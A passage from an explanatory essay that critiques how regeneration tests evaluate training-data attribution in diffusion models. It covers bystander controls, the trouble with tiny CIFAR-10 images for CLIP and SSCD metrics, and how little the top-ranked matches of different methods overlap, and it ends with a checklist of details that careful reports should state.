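Here S is the average similarity to the originals, and the bystanders are images that the removal did not target. Suppose random removal leaves both groups at 0.90, while the tested method lowers the query images to 0.70 and the bystanders to 0.85. The raw effect on the query images is 0.20, but the bystanders' drop of 0.05 reflects general damage, so the specific change is 0.15.

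In the style experiment, the difference was positive for both ukiyo-e (0.00127) and post-impressionism (0.00146). Zhang and colleagues measured the error in estimating noise, not the similarity of finished pictures, and they give no uncertainty for these figures. They removed whole styles, so the result shows that such a control can detect a specific effect, but not that any attribution method produces one.

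Adding bystander images to a pooled test would require no further training. The researchers would generate another 20 or 40 images with the original model, leave them out of the attribution, and regenerate them with the models they have already retrained. Some should show the same kinds of things as the query images, because a method has not found the sources of one particular car if removing the training images it selects ruins every car. It would also help to compare the overall image quality of each retrained model with that of the control.

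### Very small pictures

The tests use CIFAR-10 images of 32 by 32 pixels and ArtBench-10 and MS-COCO images of 64 by 64, but the common versions of CLIP take images of 224 by 224. Enlarging a CIFAR-10 image to that size turns each pixel into 49, which produces a blurry image unlike most of those CLIP was trained on. SSCD was also trained on larger images. LPIPS is less of a concern on ArtBench-10 and MS-COCO, because the human judgements behind it were about patches of 64 by 64 pixels.

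Neither Liu and colleagues nor Serrà and colleagues test how much this matters. The nearest evidence is the experiment by Ghildyal and Liu, in which shifts of a few pixels reversed the rankings of SSIM and LPIPS more often in small images than in large ones. That experiment doesn't cover CLIP or SSCD.

Small images probably don't make a weak method look good. The control images are just as small as those from the tested methods, and a metric that couldn't distinguish images at that size would give every method an AUC near 0.5. But in the paper by Serrà and colleagues, MUCS reached 0.901 on CIFAR-10 with SSCD.

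It is less clear what the metrics detect in pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. A fall in SSCD or CLIP similarity might largely reflect changes in colour and outline, even if the subject is the same. One could test this without training anything, by shrinking pairs of large pictures to 32 pixels and checking whether each metric still ranks the pairs in the same order.

### Skateboarders for a skateboarder

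Despite these weaknesses, a regeneration test is much better than judging an attribution by eye. Liu and colleagues show the eight highest-ranked training images for a generated picture of a skateboarder. Every method, including CLIP and DINO search, returned skateboarding scenes, so the top matches give no reason to prefer one method to another.

Eight images are also a tiny sample. A list of 2 per cent of MS-COCO contains about 2,366 photographs, and the rest of the list can differ a lot between methods. Serrà and colleagues measured the overlap on ArtBench-10. For the same query, the lists from MUCS and CLIP search shared only 20 per cent of their paintings, and those from MUCS and DINO search 15 per cent. Even CLIP and DINO search shared only 28 per cent. The highest overlap was 61 per cent, between D-TRAK and DAS, which work in similar ways.

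The lowest-ranked images differ more visibly. In Liu and colleagues' examples, CLIP search ranked posters full of text last, while DINO search ranked displays of food last for the skateboarder and animals last for a car. TID and TIDE ranked pictures with little visual content last, such as sparse line drawings, single objects on white backgrounds and dim night scenes. This would make sense if such pictures have little effect on the model whatever the query is, but Liu and colleagues present these rankings only as illustrations. Removing the lowest-ranked images and retraining would test the rankings, because the model's output for the query should then change less than after random removal.

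Comparing labels is more systematic than judging similarity by eye, but it can still mislead. Zhang and colleagues count how often the top-ranked painting has the same style as the generated one. With two styles to choose from, TRAK matched the style 98.5 per cent of the time, D-TRAK 97.8 per cent, DAS 99.4 per cent and their own method 100 per cent. TRAK and DAS are less than one percentage point apart on this measure, yet when Lin and colleagues ran regeneration tests on ArtBench-2, removing the paintings DAS selected changed the pictures clearly more than removing those TRAK selected.

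### What a careful report should state

Most of the problems with regeneration tests would be easier to judge if researchers reported a few more details:

- the result for each metric separately, and whether any tested method searches with the same embedding;
- the number of distinct images that each method and its control removed;
- results for at least two or three budgets;
- whether each picture had its own retrained model, and if not, what share of the removed images was on its own list;
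- the size of the change next to the AUC, along with the change after random removal;
- the change in related and unrelated pictures for which nobody removed anything;
- the size of the pictures and how the researchers resized them for each metric;
- the number of training runs, since two runs without the same images can disagree about what mattered.
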